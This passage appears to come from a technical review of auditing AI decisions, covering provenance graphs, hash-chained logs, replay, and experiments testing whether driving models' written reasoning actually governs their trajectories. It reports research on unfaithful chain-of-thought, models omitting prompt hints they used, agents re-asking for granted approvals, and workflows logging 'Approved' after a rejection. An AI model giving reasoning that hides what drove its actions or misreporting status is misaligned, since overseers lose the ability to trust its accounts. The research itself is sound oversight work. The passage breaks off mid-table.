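A list of records in time order does not show which output went into which later step. A provenance graph adds these connections. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, give it two kinds of node: items, such as a document, a claim or an output, and events, such as a model run or a call to another program. Labelled links connect them. For a planner built like NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the graph of the crossing would contain these paths:

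- camera frames → language model run → reasoning trace
- camera frames + reasoning trace → trajectory generator run → trajectory
- trajectory → safety check → brake command → measured speed

An investigator can trace the paths back from the measured speed to everything that could have affected it. If the safety check had replaced the trajectory with an emergency stop, the graph would show that the brake command came from the check, not the planner.

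Wang and colleagues distinguish links of influence, which show what affected a result, from links of support, which show what justifies it. Camera frames support the claim that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk if the pedestrian is visible in them, which someone has to judge by looking at the frames. The frames can support the claim even if they had no influence on the planner's output. Influence can also exist without support, as when a false note in an agent's memory causes an action without justifying it.

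Software can build most of the links automatically if each record includes the identifiers of the records it drew on. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating accidents that involve several agents, requires each agent to list the earlier messages it acted on and rejects any command that lists none. Du and Chen treat the list as the agent's admission that it acted because of those messages. That is reasonable when a human supervisor names the alarm she responded to. But if a program lists everything in the model's input, the list establishes only what the model had available.

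### Making later changes detectable

After an accident, the company that holds the log may have a strong reason to edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, written *H*, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while even a small change gives a different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function whose hashes have 64 characters. The hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

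h_t = H(h_{t−1}, record_t)

Here h_t is the hash stored with record *t*. The first record has no predecessor, so the system uses a fixed starting value, h_0.

With a toy hash function, the reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Each record is a single speed. Starting from h_0 = 1, the function multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds 11 times the speed, and keeps the last three digits. The car slows from 40 to 31 to 22 km/h over two seconds, and someone later changes the middle speed to 25 so that the car appears to have braked harder.

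| Record | Original speed | Stored hash | Speed after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 477 | 40 | 477 |
| 2 | 31 | 990 | 25 | 924 |
| 3 | 22 | 872 | 22 | 430 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 924 for record 2, finds 990 in the file and knows that something has changed. The forger could replace 990 with 924, but then record 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the one before. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every hash from record 2 to the end. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since many different speeds would give the same three digits. SHA-256 is not.)

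A forger who controls the whole file can do that and still produce a valid chain. Cutting records off the end also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The auditor can detect either change only with a copy of a recent hash that the forger could not reach. If an insurer had received the value 872 on the day of the drive, the auditor would know that a file ending in 430 had been altered. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service. In Audita, the recorder regularly seals a batch of messages under one hash, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator can all hold a copy.

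Du and Chen's proofs do not cover deletions made before a batch is sealed. This gap matters when a car crashes. If the car sends out a hash once a minute, nobody outside it will have confirmed the records from the last minute before the crash.

A hash chain cannot prove that any entry, including the first, was true or complete when the software wrote it. The chain will preserve an image from a misaligned camera, and every hash will match even if the developer configured the logger to leave out the reasoning trace. Audita reduces the problem of missing entries by having recipients acknowledge each message, so a receipt remains if the message disappears, but receipts cannot reveal the omission of something that was never sent.

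### What logging systems have recorded and measured

*AgentTrace* by AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) is a Python package that wraps an agent's functions and logs one event when a call starts and another when it ends. It keeps three kinds of log: operational (function calls and timings), cognitive (prompts, answers and reasoning) and contextual (databases, files and web services). The package stores the model's reasoning as a separate event only if the model's output marks it off from the answer.

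The wrapper stores summaries of each call's arguments and results, which are enough to reconstruct a timeline but may not be enough to rerun the call. The agent keeps running when logging fails, so it can act without leaving a record. That is probably right for a car, which must be able to brake even when a disk is full. Prescribing allows more time, so a developer could make the tool hold each order until its record is saved. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the wrapper's overhead as low but report no measurements.

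Ojewale and colleagues pay more attention to the people around the model. Their open-source library logs training runs, tests and deployments, as well as who approved a release, who waived a safeguard and why. In the acne example, the log could show that a developer edited the prompt on Monday and that unusual prescriptions began on Tuesday. For live requests, the library stores hashes of the request and the response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. An investigator can use the hashes to confirm that a saved text is the original, but not to recover a text that nobody saved. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest, again without measuring it.

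In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a design that nobody has built. In their example, a patient has suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system retrieves a sepsis guideline, recommends 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight, and shows the clinician the guideline's rating, a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The log keeps the question, the retrieved passage and a hash of the reasoning. Its "inference chain" field is supposed to contain the exact steps by which the system reached its answer. With a language model, however, the software can fill this field only with retrieved passages and text the model wrote, so the field cannot record those exact steps.

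Du and Chen provide by far the most measurements. In Audita, each agent signs its messages with a private key, so nobody else can write in its name. After an accident, the software removes a message, reruns the episode and checks whether the harm still occurs. An agent gets a responsibility of 1 if removing its message alone would have prevented the harm. If two agents each sent a command that would have caused the harm by itself, each gets a responsibility of 1/2.

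Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems, and on simulated accidents in a robot facility. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and the true degrees of responsibility. On the mathematics failures, a language model that read the log and named a culprit had an average error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for Audita and 0.223 for a game-theory method of dividing blame. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time.

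When Du and Chen added forged entries to an unsigned copy of the log, the error rose to 0.365 and the analysis identified an innocent agent as responsible in all 450 trials. The same forgeries did not change the result from the signed log. Signing added 393 bytes per message and 118 kilobytes per incident. The analysis takes much more computing time as the number of interacting messages grows, from about one second with 8 messages to 62 seconds with 14.

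The advantage depends on being able to rerun the episode. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 41% of cases, while the language-model judges did so in 41% to 51%. The advantage also depends on how much of the agents' coordination is recorded. When the agents exchanged 31% of it outside the recorded channel, an average of 0.157 of responsibility went undetected, although no innocent agent was blamed for it.

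Audita's smallest unit of analysis is a message between agents. In a system like Senna-2, where a language model sends an instruction to a separate planner, an investigator could remove the instruction and see what the planner does without it. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and trajectory in one stream, so there is no message between them to remove. For AutoVLA, Audita could establish that the model caused the car to brake, but not which part of the model's input or reasoning did.

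This kind of tamper-proofing is still rare. Wang and colleagues found that the works they surveyed seldom report it, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain from evidence to action.

### Whether a recorded approval governed the action

The prescription record contains the entry "physician approved unchanged". An auditor would assume that the order went out because of the approval, and that a refusal would have stopped it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested both assumptions for agents in retail, banking and office software. It compared each decision with the state of the business data afterwards instead of relying on the agent's own report.

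Deng and colleagues tested three language models on 100 retail cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models never took the forbidden action in the 300 runs with a rejection. In seven of the 300 runs with an approval, they left approved work unfinished, in several cases because the model asked again for permission it already had.

The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause and restart, even though it had stored the approvals. The approved steps were missing from its list of pending work, and all 672 actions ran once the scheduling was fixed. Google's Agent Development Kit executed only one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in one reply. In a banking test with a third framework, a transfer was approved on the condition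 that the account held a minimum reserve. Another payment used up the reserve before the transfer went out, but the agent sent the money anyway in all four cases.

Deng and colleagues also ran 59 comparable public workflows built with the automation tool n8n. Four of them carried out the protected action after a person had clicked "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but then wrote "Approved" into the status field. All four had passed a check that only tested whether an approval step was present.

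The researchers selected cases that were likely to reveal problems, so these numbers are not estimates of how often approvals fail in everyday use. None of the systems drove a car or treated a patient, but the same faults could easily occur in a prescribing tool. If the patient reports a pregnancy after the physician approves the cream but before the pharmacy dispenses it, the approval should no longer count. An auditor therefore needs the exact order the physician approved, the conditions attached to it, and the pharmacy's own record of what it dispensed. In a car, the onboard safety check takes the physician's place, and the auditor needs evidence that the car never executes a trajectory that fails the check.

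### Running the step again

Replay means running a recorded step again with the same input, model and settings. If the output matches, the stored input and model version are enough to reproduce the stored plan. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the system can produce different outputs from the same input.

The simplest cause of a mismatch is a missing seed. Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, and Alpamayo-R1 starts each trajectory from random numbers. Without the seed, the investigator may get a different plan that the model could have produced at the crossing, instead of the one it did produce. A developer can instead make the model always choose the most likely token, but the trajectory will still start from random numbers.

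Small numerical differences are harder to eliminate. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A real processor keeps many more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions, and a server that handles several requests together may add in a different order from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and all the later text depends on that choice.

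To replay a plan exactly, Du and Chen require fixed model weights, fixed seeds and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. They found that running several requests together prevented exact repetition, even in server modes designed to avoid the problem. This condition is easier to meet in a car, where the planner may have its own computer, than in a clinic that uses a model over the internet and can't control what else the server is running.

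The clinic also cannot stop the provider from replacing the model. For closed commercial models, Xu suggests that the developer log the version and settings while the hospital logs all inputs and outputs. These logs keep a record of what happened, but nobody can run the step again if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

Where exact replay is impossible, an investigator can run the step many times and compare frequencies. Suppose the question is whether the patient's age affected the choice of cream. The investigator runs the original file *n* times and a file with a different age *n* times, and compares how often the model chooses the cream. Du and Chen use a margin of error for each frequency:

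ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

α is the accepted risk of a false finding. The observed difference must exceed the smallest difference of interest by at least 2ε. With α at 5% and 100 runs of each file, 2ε is about 30 percentage points, so the test would detect only a very large effect. With 1,000 runs of each, 2ε falls to about 9 points. That many runs is practical for a text prompt but slow for a long simulated drive.

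An investigator can rerun a single step of a driving planner from its stored camera frames. But if the planner brakes later for a pedestrian in the rerun than it did originally, the next frames should show the car closer to the pedestrian, and no camera recorded that view. Continuing the rerun then requires a simulator, and the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### The costs of storage, privacy and retention

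The reasoning trace takes up almost no space compared with video. The rough estimates in the table are for a hypothetical car with six cameras, each producing compressed video at 5 megabits per second. Its planner runs ten times a second and writes a 2-kilobyte text record each time, enough for about fifty words of reasoning, 64 trajectory points, identifiers and hashes. The last row is for the exact images the model receives, at Alpamayo-R1's size of 448 by 280 pixels, with three bytes per pixel and ten images per second from each camera.

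| Stored data | 14 seconds around a collision | One hour | 400 hours, roughly a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text records | 0.28 MB | 72 MB | 29 GB |
| Compressed video | 53 MB | 13.5 GB | 5.4 TB |
| Exact model images | 316 MB | 81 GB | 32.5 TB |

On these assumptions, compressed video takes up almost 190 times as much space as text. Adding 393 bytes of signatures to each record, as in Audita, would make the text only about a fifth larger. A manufacturer could keep a year of reasoning traces on a cheap memory card, so lack of space is a weak reason not to store them.

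Exact images matter for replay because video compression discards detail. Given compressed video, the model would receive slightly different pixels and might produce a different plan. A sensible compromise would be to keep text for the whole drive and exact images only around important events, although, as with the DSSAD, an uneventful stop would leave no images.

A prescription log is much smaller. At 20 kilobytes per record, including the retrieved passages, a million prescriptions would take up 20 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the log contains medical histories, just as street video contains the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to be filmed. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection.

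Most ways of protecting the patient's privacy leave the investigator with less information. Ojewale and colleagues prefer descriptive data to raw text, and Xu would, where possible, log which fields of a patient's file the model read instead of their contents. But a record that the model read "age" and "pregnancy status" is not enough to rerun the acne prescription. Alu and Oluwadare would store patient data as hashes. Unless the system mixes in a secret value first, this is weak protection for simple values, because anyone can hash every age from 0 to 110 and see which one matches.

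A better option, which Alu and Oluwadare's design also supports, is to keep the full data in the hospital's protected storage and put only a hash of each log entry in the shared, tamper-evident chain. An investigator can get the original under the hospital's normal access rules. When the retention period ends, the hospital can delete the data without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the hash.

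Xu proposes keeping clinical logs as long as medical records, which means 7 to 30 years depending on the country and the patient's age. Children's logs would be kept at least until the child reaches adulthood and the period in which they can sue has ended. The EU AI Act's minimum is six months. Text will probably still be readable after thirty years, but keeping the model in working order for that long, along with its software and perhaps the processors it ran on, would be far more expensive. Without a working model, an auditor could read the log but not replay it.

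Logging can also harm staff. A log entry showing that the physician spent 48 seconds on the acne prescription could reveal careless approval, but an employer could also use thousands of such entries to rank its doctors by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to surveil workers and recommend recording who views the logs.

### What happened and why

Suppose the log of the crossing holds the exact images, the seed and the model version. Suppose also that an insurer has a copy of the latest hash and that a replay reproduces every word and trajectory point. The investigator can then establish what the car received, what the model wrote, which trajectory it chose and when the brakes came on. She can also rule out that someone added the sentence about the pedestrian after the event.

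The provenance graph and replay cannot show whether the pedestrian or the van made the car slow down. The graph shows that the images and the reasoning trace both reached the trajectory generator, but not how much each influenced the trajectory. Replaying an unchanged step produces the same braking whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or the van. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit for their own audit trails, which establish the sequence of events but not their causes. Xu likewise uses traceability to establish what happened and separate explanation methods to establish why.

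Finding the cause takes an intervention, for which the log gives the investigator an exact starting point.

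## What it means for a plan to follow from its stated reasoning

An investigator who edits the sentence about the pedestrian and reruns the planner needs to know in advance which result would show that the sentence mattered. This requires a precise definition of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

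Training can easily produce explanations that are only plausible. If a model learns to explain itself by imitating human-written explanations, training rewards text that a person might have written, whether or not it is related to the model's computation. Driving models learn from annotated examples of reasoning, so the same risk applies to them.

Reading a trace more carefully doesn't show whether the plan followed from it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only how plausible an explanation is, because anyone who could see whether it matched the computation would already understand the model. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of a match. In their invented example, a system highlights random words of its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better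 decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model chose its answers.

A plan does not necessarily follow from its stated reasoning just because the reasoning improves it, as Foutter and colleagues stress. In their example, a car changes lanes and its reasoning trace cites a fallen tree. If the trace is faithful, the same car should drive straight on when the tree is gone. Robotics researchers sometimes use "faithfulness" to mean only consistency. For example, *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions.

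### The strict chain

Foutter and colleagues turn the idea into a formal condition. Let *o* be the observation (camera images and the car's own state), *z* the reasoning trace and *a* the trajectory. The trace has three steps. At the crossing they might be:

- *z₁*, the scene: "a pedestrian is stepping onto a marked crosswalk"
- *z₂*, the justification: "the pedestrian has priority, so the car should let her pass"
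- *z₃*, the decision: "yield; keep lane"

A planner of this kind defines a probability for every combination of trace and trajectory, given the observation. In general, each step can depend on everything before it:

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z₁* | *o*) · π(*z₂* | *z₁*, *o*) · π(*z₃* | *z₁*, *z₂*, *o*) · π(*a* | *z₁*, *z₂*, *z₃*, *o*)

In a strict chain, each step depends only on the one before:

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z₁* | *o*) · p(*z₂* | *z₁*) · p(*z₃* | *z₂*) · p(*a* | *z₃*)

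The observation now appears only in the first factor. The model uses it to describe the scene and makes every later choice from the text alone, so anything in the observation that affects the trajectory has to pass through the text.

The next condition concerns interventions. Writing do(*z₃* = *z₃*′) means that an experimenter overwrites the decision with another one. A planner is "mechanistically faithful" in Foutter and colleagues' sense only if

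p(*a* | do(*z₃* = *z₃*′), *o*) = p(*a* | *z₃*′)

The observation appears on the left-hand side but not on the right-hand side, so the images can't alter the result after the edit. If the experimenter replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the images would have led it to stay in its lane. If the experimenter edits an earlier step, the model writes new later steps from the edited one, and the right-hand side becomes an average over the steps it might write.

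Such edits are generally impractical to run throughout training, so Foutter and colleagues look for something they can check in finished traces. They choose five pairs: observation and scene, scene and justification, justification and decision, decision and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. For each pair (*u*, *v*), R(*u*, *v*) is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not. The score of the whole trace is the product:

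F = R(*o*, *z₁*) · R(*z₁*, *z₂*) · R(*z₂*, *z₃*) · R(*z₃*, *a*) · R(*z₂*, *a*)

One failure makes F zero. The last pair skips a step, to catch a trajectory that fits the decision but not the reason for it. A car that slows slightly and passes in front of the pedestrian might just about count as yielding, but it does not let her pass. (Foutter and colleagues later train a critic model to make these checks.)

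### What the consistency checks can prove

Foutter and colleagues prove that every trace from a mechanistically faithful planner has F = 1, assuming the checks never err. The model generates each step from the one before it, so the later step's content derives from the earlier step and the check on that pair passes. The justification can influence the trajectory only through the decision between them, so the trajectory's content still traces back to the justification and that check passes too. All five factors are therefore 1, and so is their product, F.

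A plan can be generated from its stated reasoning and still be inconsistent with it. A car with crossed wiring might turn left whenever its text is "turn right". The text completely controls the steering, so the car meets the intervention condition, but any human checker would mark the trajectory as inconsistent. A model might also describe a pedestrian who isn't there and brake because of that description. The grounding check fails, although the sentence did cause the braking. Tang and colleagues separate grounding from reliance because a plan may not depend on a correct trace, or may depend on a wrong one. A failed check shows a fault in the planner or its text, but does not always show that the text had no effect.

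Foutter and colleagues point out that the converse of the theorem is false, and an example with two simple cars shows this. Each car has a camera and writes "pedestrian, yield" if the image shows a pedestrian and "clear, keep speed" if it doesn't. Car A's controller receives only the text, while Car B's receives only the image.

| Image | Text | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | "Pedestrian, yield" | Brakes | Brakes |
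| No pedestrian | "Clear, keep speed" | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Pedestrian | "Clear, keep speed" (edited) | Keeps speed | Brakes |
| No pedestrian | "Pedestrian, yield" (edited) | Brakes | Keeps speed |

Ordinary driving produces only the top two rows, where both cars always have true descriptions and matching manoeuvres, so F is always 1. In car B, the image causes both the text and the braking. Logs of ordinary driving cannot distinguish the cars, however many are collected, but the edited rows distinguish them immediately.

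Real systems can be built like car B. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments because its planning component does not take the written reasoning as input. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concludes from masking tests that current driving VLAs produce their language in parallel with the trajectory, a stronger claim than other experiments support.

Car B's text is a good guide to its behaviour only if the text generator and the controller interpret the image in the same way. If a person is pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, for example, the generator might write "pedestrian" while the controller, which was trained on people walking empty-handed, maintains the car's speed.

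### A driver who also watches the road

A strict chain, which generates the trajectory from the decision label alone, is too restrictive for actual driving. The annotation scheme in Foutter and colleagues' paper has eight labels for speed and twelve for sideways movement, which makes 96 possible decisions. "Yield; keep lane" is the same decision whether the crosswalk is 40 metres away or 15. At 40 km/h, stopping within 40 metres takes steady braking of about 1.5 m/s², while stopping within 15 metres takes hard braking of about 4.1 m/s². A strict chain has no way to choose between them.

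A longer label could include the distance, but it would also have to include the bend in the road, the wet surface and the cyclist alongside, which all change as the car moves. Foutter and colleagues call the assumption strong. They adopt it partly because it lets each link in the chain be checked on its own. The general policy they start from keeps the observation available at every step. None of the four models that Manalu and colleagues tested is a strict chain, since all of them also use the scene.

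Human drivers don't meet the condition either. A driver who decides to stop for a pedestrian keeps watching the road to judge how hard to brake. Nobody would call her reason false on that account, since it still determined her choice to stop.

Tang and colleagues propose, roughly, that an edit to high-level reasoning should change something equally high-level, such as whether the car yields, but need not change every point of the trajectory by a predictable amount. They add that the edited text must be valid for the situation, because a model may behave strangely when given text it would never produce, and that edits to irrelevant text should change nothing. Manalu and colleagues build this last requirement into their measurements by also rewording each trace without changing its meaning, then subtracting the effect of the rewording from that of the real edit.

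Even at the level of manoeuvres, a planner that always followed its text would be dangerous. In the third row of the table, car A drives at a pedestrian because its text is wrong. A sensible engineer would let the camera input, or a separate safety check, override the text there. If an auditor then found that the text had little effect in that scene, this would reflect good engineering, provided that the log records the override and the manufacturer does not present the trace as the reason for the braking.

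### Measuring partial dependence

If both the text and the image may properly influence the plan, the auditor needs to know how much of an effect passes through the text. Statisticians measure this with mediation analysis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies it to language models that answer multiple-choice questions, and it can also be applied to the crossing. The table gives invented probabilities that the car brakes.

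| | Text: "clear" | Text: "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Image without pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Image with pedestrian | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The total effect of the pedestrian is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. To find the direct effect, the experimenter adds the pedestrian to the image but keeps the old text, which gives 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. To find the indirect effect, she keeps the empty image and changes only the text, which gives 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. These two effects add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.10 appears only when the image and text change together.

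Conventions differ on how to count that 0.10. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which analyses agents that act in several steps, defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which here would be 0.30. The text therefore accounts for 22% of the same car's braking under one definition and 33% under the other, so a manufacturer that reports a share has to state how it calculated it. Both calculations also use a cell in which image and text contradict each other. The model's training data may never have included such a combination, and its behaviour there may reveal little about ordinary driving.

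Researchers with access to a model's internal values can construct a similar score. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replace the values at the positions of the reasoning text with values from a run without reasoning, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. They then repeat this at other, randomly chosen positions. Apart from safeguards for very small effects, the score is the first fall minus the second, divided by their sum. For example, falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A score near zero at one layer does not prove that the model bypassed its reasoning text, because earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information to other positions.

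Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for a graded measure of this kind. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because an explanation simpler than the computation it describes must lose information, and so will be wrong for some input. They would rather know for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. To make a useful claim about the crossing, a manufacturer would state the conditions (marked crosswalks in daylight, say), how often changing the stated reason changed the manoeuvre, how often merely rewording it did, and how often a safety check took over. An auditor could test such a claim, but not one as vague as "the model explains its decisions".

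### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Researchers who accept that faithfulness comes in degrees still disagree about whether to call a reasoning trace an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it isn't one without further verification. They set four conditions: each stated step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose all the critical causes (though not every internal calculation), and the reasoning must be sound. They are less firm about soundness, since a faithful account of a model that reasons badly will contain bad reasoning.

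Barez and colleagues' best argument is based on how these models compute. A language model processes information along many routes at once, while a written trace is a single sequence of steps, so it can describe at most part of that processing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. It gave this account after answering, so the case is weaker evidence about text written before an answer. In 2025 experiments that put hints in the prompt, which Barez and colleagues also cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

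Testing is also harder when a model can reach the same answer by more than one route. If a model still answers 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for √144, the deleted step may have had no effect on the original answer, or the model may have used it and switched to another route only because it was missing.

Barez and colleagues worry more about how chain-of-thought is used than about terminology. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 14 of 37 among papers on autonomous systems. In one of their examples, a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, the trace reads "no obstacles ahead", and the engineers look for the wrong fault.

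Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as thought. They describe experiments on small models that learned to solve mazes from worked examples, each with a maze, a record of a search algorithm's steps and the correct path. For some models, the researchers swapped the search records between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze they accompanied. These models solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped records. The text before an answer can evidently help a model even when it doesn't mean what a reader takes it to mean.

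A maze solver with swapped records is very different from a driving model that writes English, and the experiment doesn't show that any particular driving trace is empty. But it does show that if a model drives better when it writes reasons, that doesn't establish that the reasons are why it drives well. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes stronger evidence: changing a relevant step changes the answer, an equal amount of meaningless computation doesn't bring the same benefit, and the model's internal state settles on an answer as the text develops rather than before it.

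Kambhampati and colleagues also report a study in which people who could not check an answer themselves saw it with or without the model's text. The text made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers propose verifying the solution instead of the text. Safety checks for drug interactions or predicted collisions do part of this, but no program can certify that the cream was the best choice for this patient.

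Zaman and Srivastava, however, argue that critics confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Their prompts include a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the professor, its reasoning counts as unfaithful under the usual test. At least 80% of the traces from three smaller models failed this test. But measurements of the indirect effect showed that traces that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the hint's influence, which would correspond to the 0.20 in the earlier example of the image and text. The reasoning therefore contributed to the answer even though, like a summary, it was incomplete.

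They also sampled many traces for each question. With 16 attempts, one model had a probability of nearly 0.9 of mentioning the professor at least once, which suggests that a single trace often omits something the model can put into words. But when the hint was an answer hidden in formatting or metadata, the smaller models hardly ever mentioned it, however many attempts they had. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

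They are right about that, but an auditor may care more about the omission than about what to call it. Suppose a patient's age leads the prescribing model to mention her dry skin, which her file confirms, and that mention leads it to choose a particular cream. Her age affects the choice only through the text, so the model could satisfy even the strict chain, but a reader of the rationale would not learn that her age determined which true facts the model mentioned.

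## Experiments that edit a driving model's reasoning or inputs

With a model's weights and a recorded scene, a researcher can change the written reasoning or one of the inputs and see whether the trajectory changes. Several groups have done this with driving VLAs, and they agree that the written reasoning can match the trajectory but have little influence on it. Their conclusions differ on how much the reasoning matters in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, partly because they measured different things.

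### Training without reasoning, images or motion data

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025; not the group that built Senna-2) used ablation, leaving out one kind of information at a time and measuring how much worse the model drove. They made about 50,000 training examples, covering 61 kinds of situation, from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving. Each example contains camera images and a text input, which they call the priors, giving the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal. The target output is a written analysis of the scene, followed by the human driver's trajectory. GPT-4.1 wrote these analyses from a prompt that included the driver's future trajectory and an instruction to phrase the decision as a prediction. People checked a random tenth of the analyses.

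The researchers then trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, on versions of these data with different parts missing. They tested each copy on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. The open-loop score, out of 100, compares the planned trajectory with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The table gives the results for three seconds ahead.

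| Information the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Error at last point | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 1.02 m | 2.2% |
| Images and priors | 92.6 | 92.6 | 1.02 m | 2.6% |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.98 m | 2.5% |
| Images and reasoning, priors without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 2.08 m | 5.1% |
| Images and reasoning, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 | 4.60 m | 6.6% |

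Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, while leaving out the priors lowered the open-loop score by 38 points and the closed-loop score by 13. A second base model, LLaVA-1.6, drove just as well without images or reasoning as with both. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

The model without cameras casts doubt on that conclusion. If a model can score 92.5 without cameras, reasoning has very little chance to improve results on this test, and the score doesn't show that a car in traffic can do without cameras. Over three seconds, cars mostly continue their current motion. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the recent positions show the car slowing, and a model can continue the slowing without any information about its cause.

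Even on a harder test, an ablation made at training time could not show whether a particular model uses its written reasons, because each round of training produces a different model. A model that never learned to write reasons may score as well as one that did by finding another route from its inputs to the trajectory, but the model that writes reasons may still use them. A higher score for the model that writes reasons would also be ambiguous, because training on written reasons could improve a model's internal picture of the road even if the finished model ignored the text while driving. Manalu and colleagues make the objection about equal scores and respond by editing one finished model's text in one scene.

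Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The scores stayed about the same. The rewards were for correct positions, correct speeds and the right answer format, and didn't depend on whether the plan followed from the reasoning, so there was little reason to expect a stronger link between the two.

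Their tests on finished models are more informative. In one, they added a false sideways speed, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, to the text input and left the images unchanged. The planned endpoint moved sideways by 8.7 metres for their own reinforcement-trained model and by 7.6 metres for OmniDrive. A car doing 40 km/h that really drifted sideways at a tenth of its speed would move only about 3.3 metres sideways in three seconds. In another test, they mirrored the car's past positions, so that a car that had been moving over from the left appeared to have come from the right. Both models reversed the direction of their plans, but the reinforcement-trained model often still wrote a correct argument for going left while its trajectory went right.

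In those cases the text did not determine the direction, though it may have had some effect elsewhere. Song and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it generates new ones. In the final layer, 27% of the trajectory tokens' attention went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but 19% is hard to reconcile with describing reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected.

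### Replacing the text while the car drives

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber's AV Labs directly edited the reasoning text of ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each planning step, they replaced the reasoning the model had just written with their own text, then had the model compute a trajectory from the same images and random seed. For the Alpamayo models, they rebuilt the key-value cache to hold the values the model would have stored if it had written the new text itself.

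The act of replacing text might itself disturb the trajectory, so as a control the researchers removed each model's own text and put the same text back. The Alpamayo trajectories didn't change at all, and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres. Any larger change after an edit must therefore come from the new text.

ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. It looked like the most trustworthy of the three by this measure alone, but the edits led to a very different conclusion. The table shows how much each inserted text changed the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds on an empty city street.

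| Text inserted into ORION | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.00 m |
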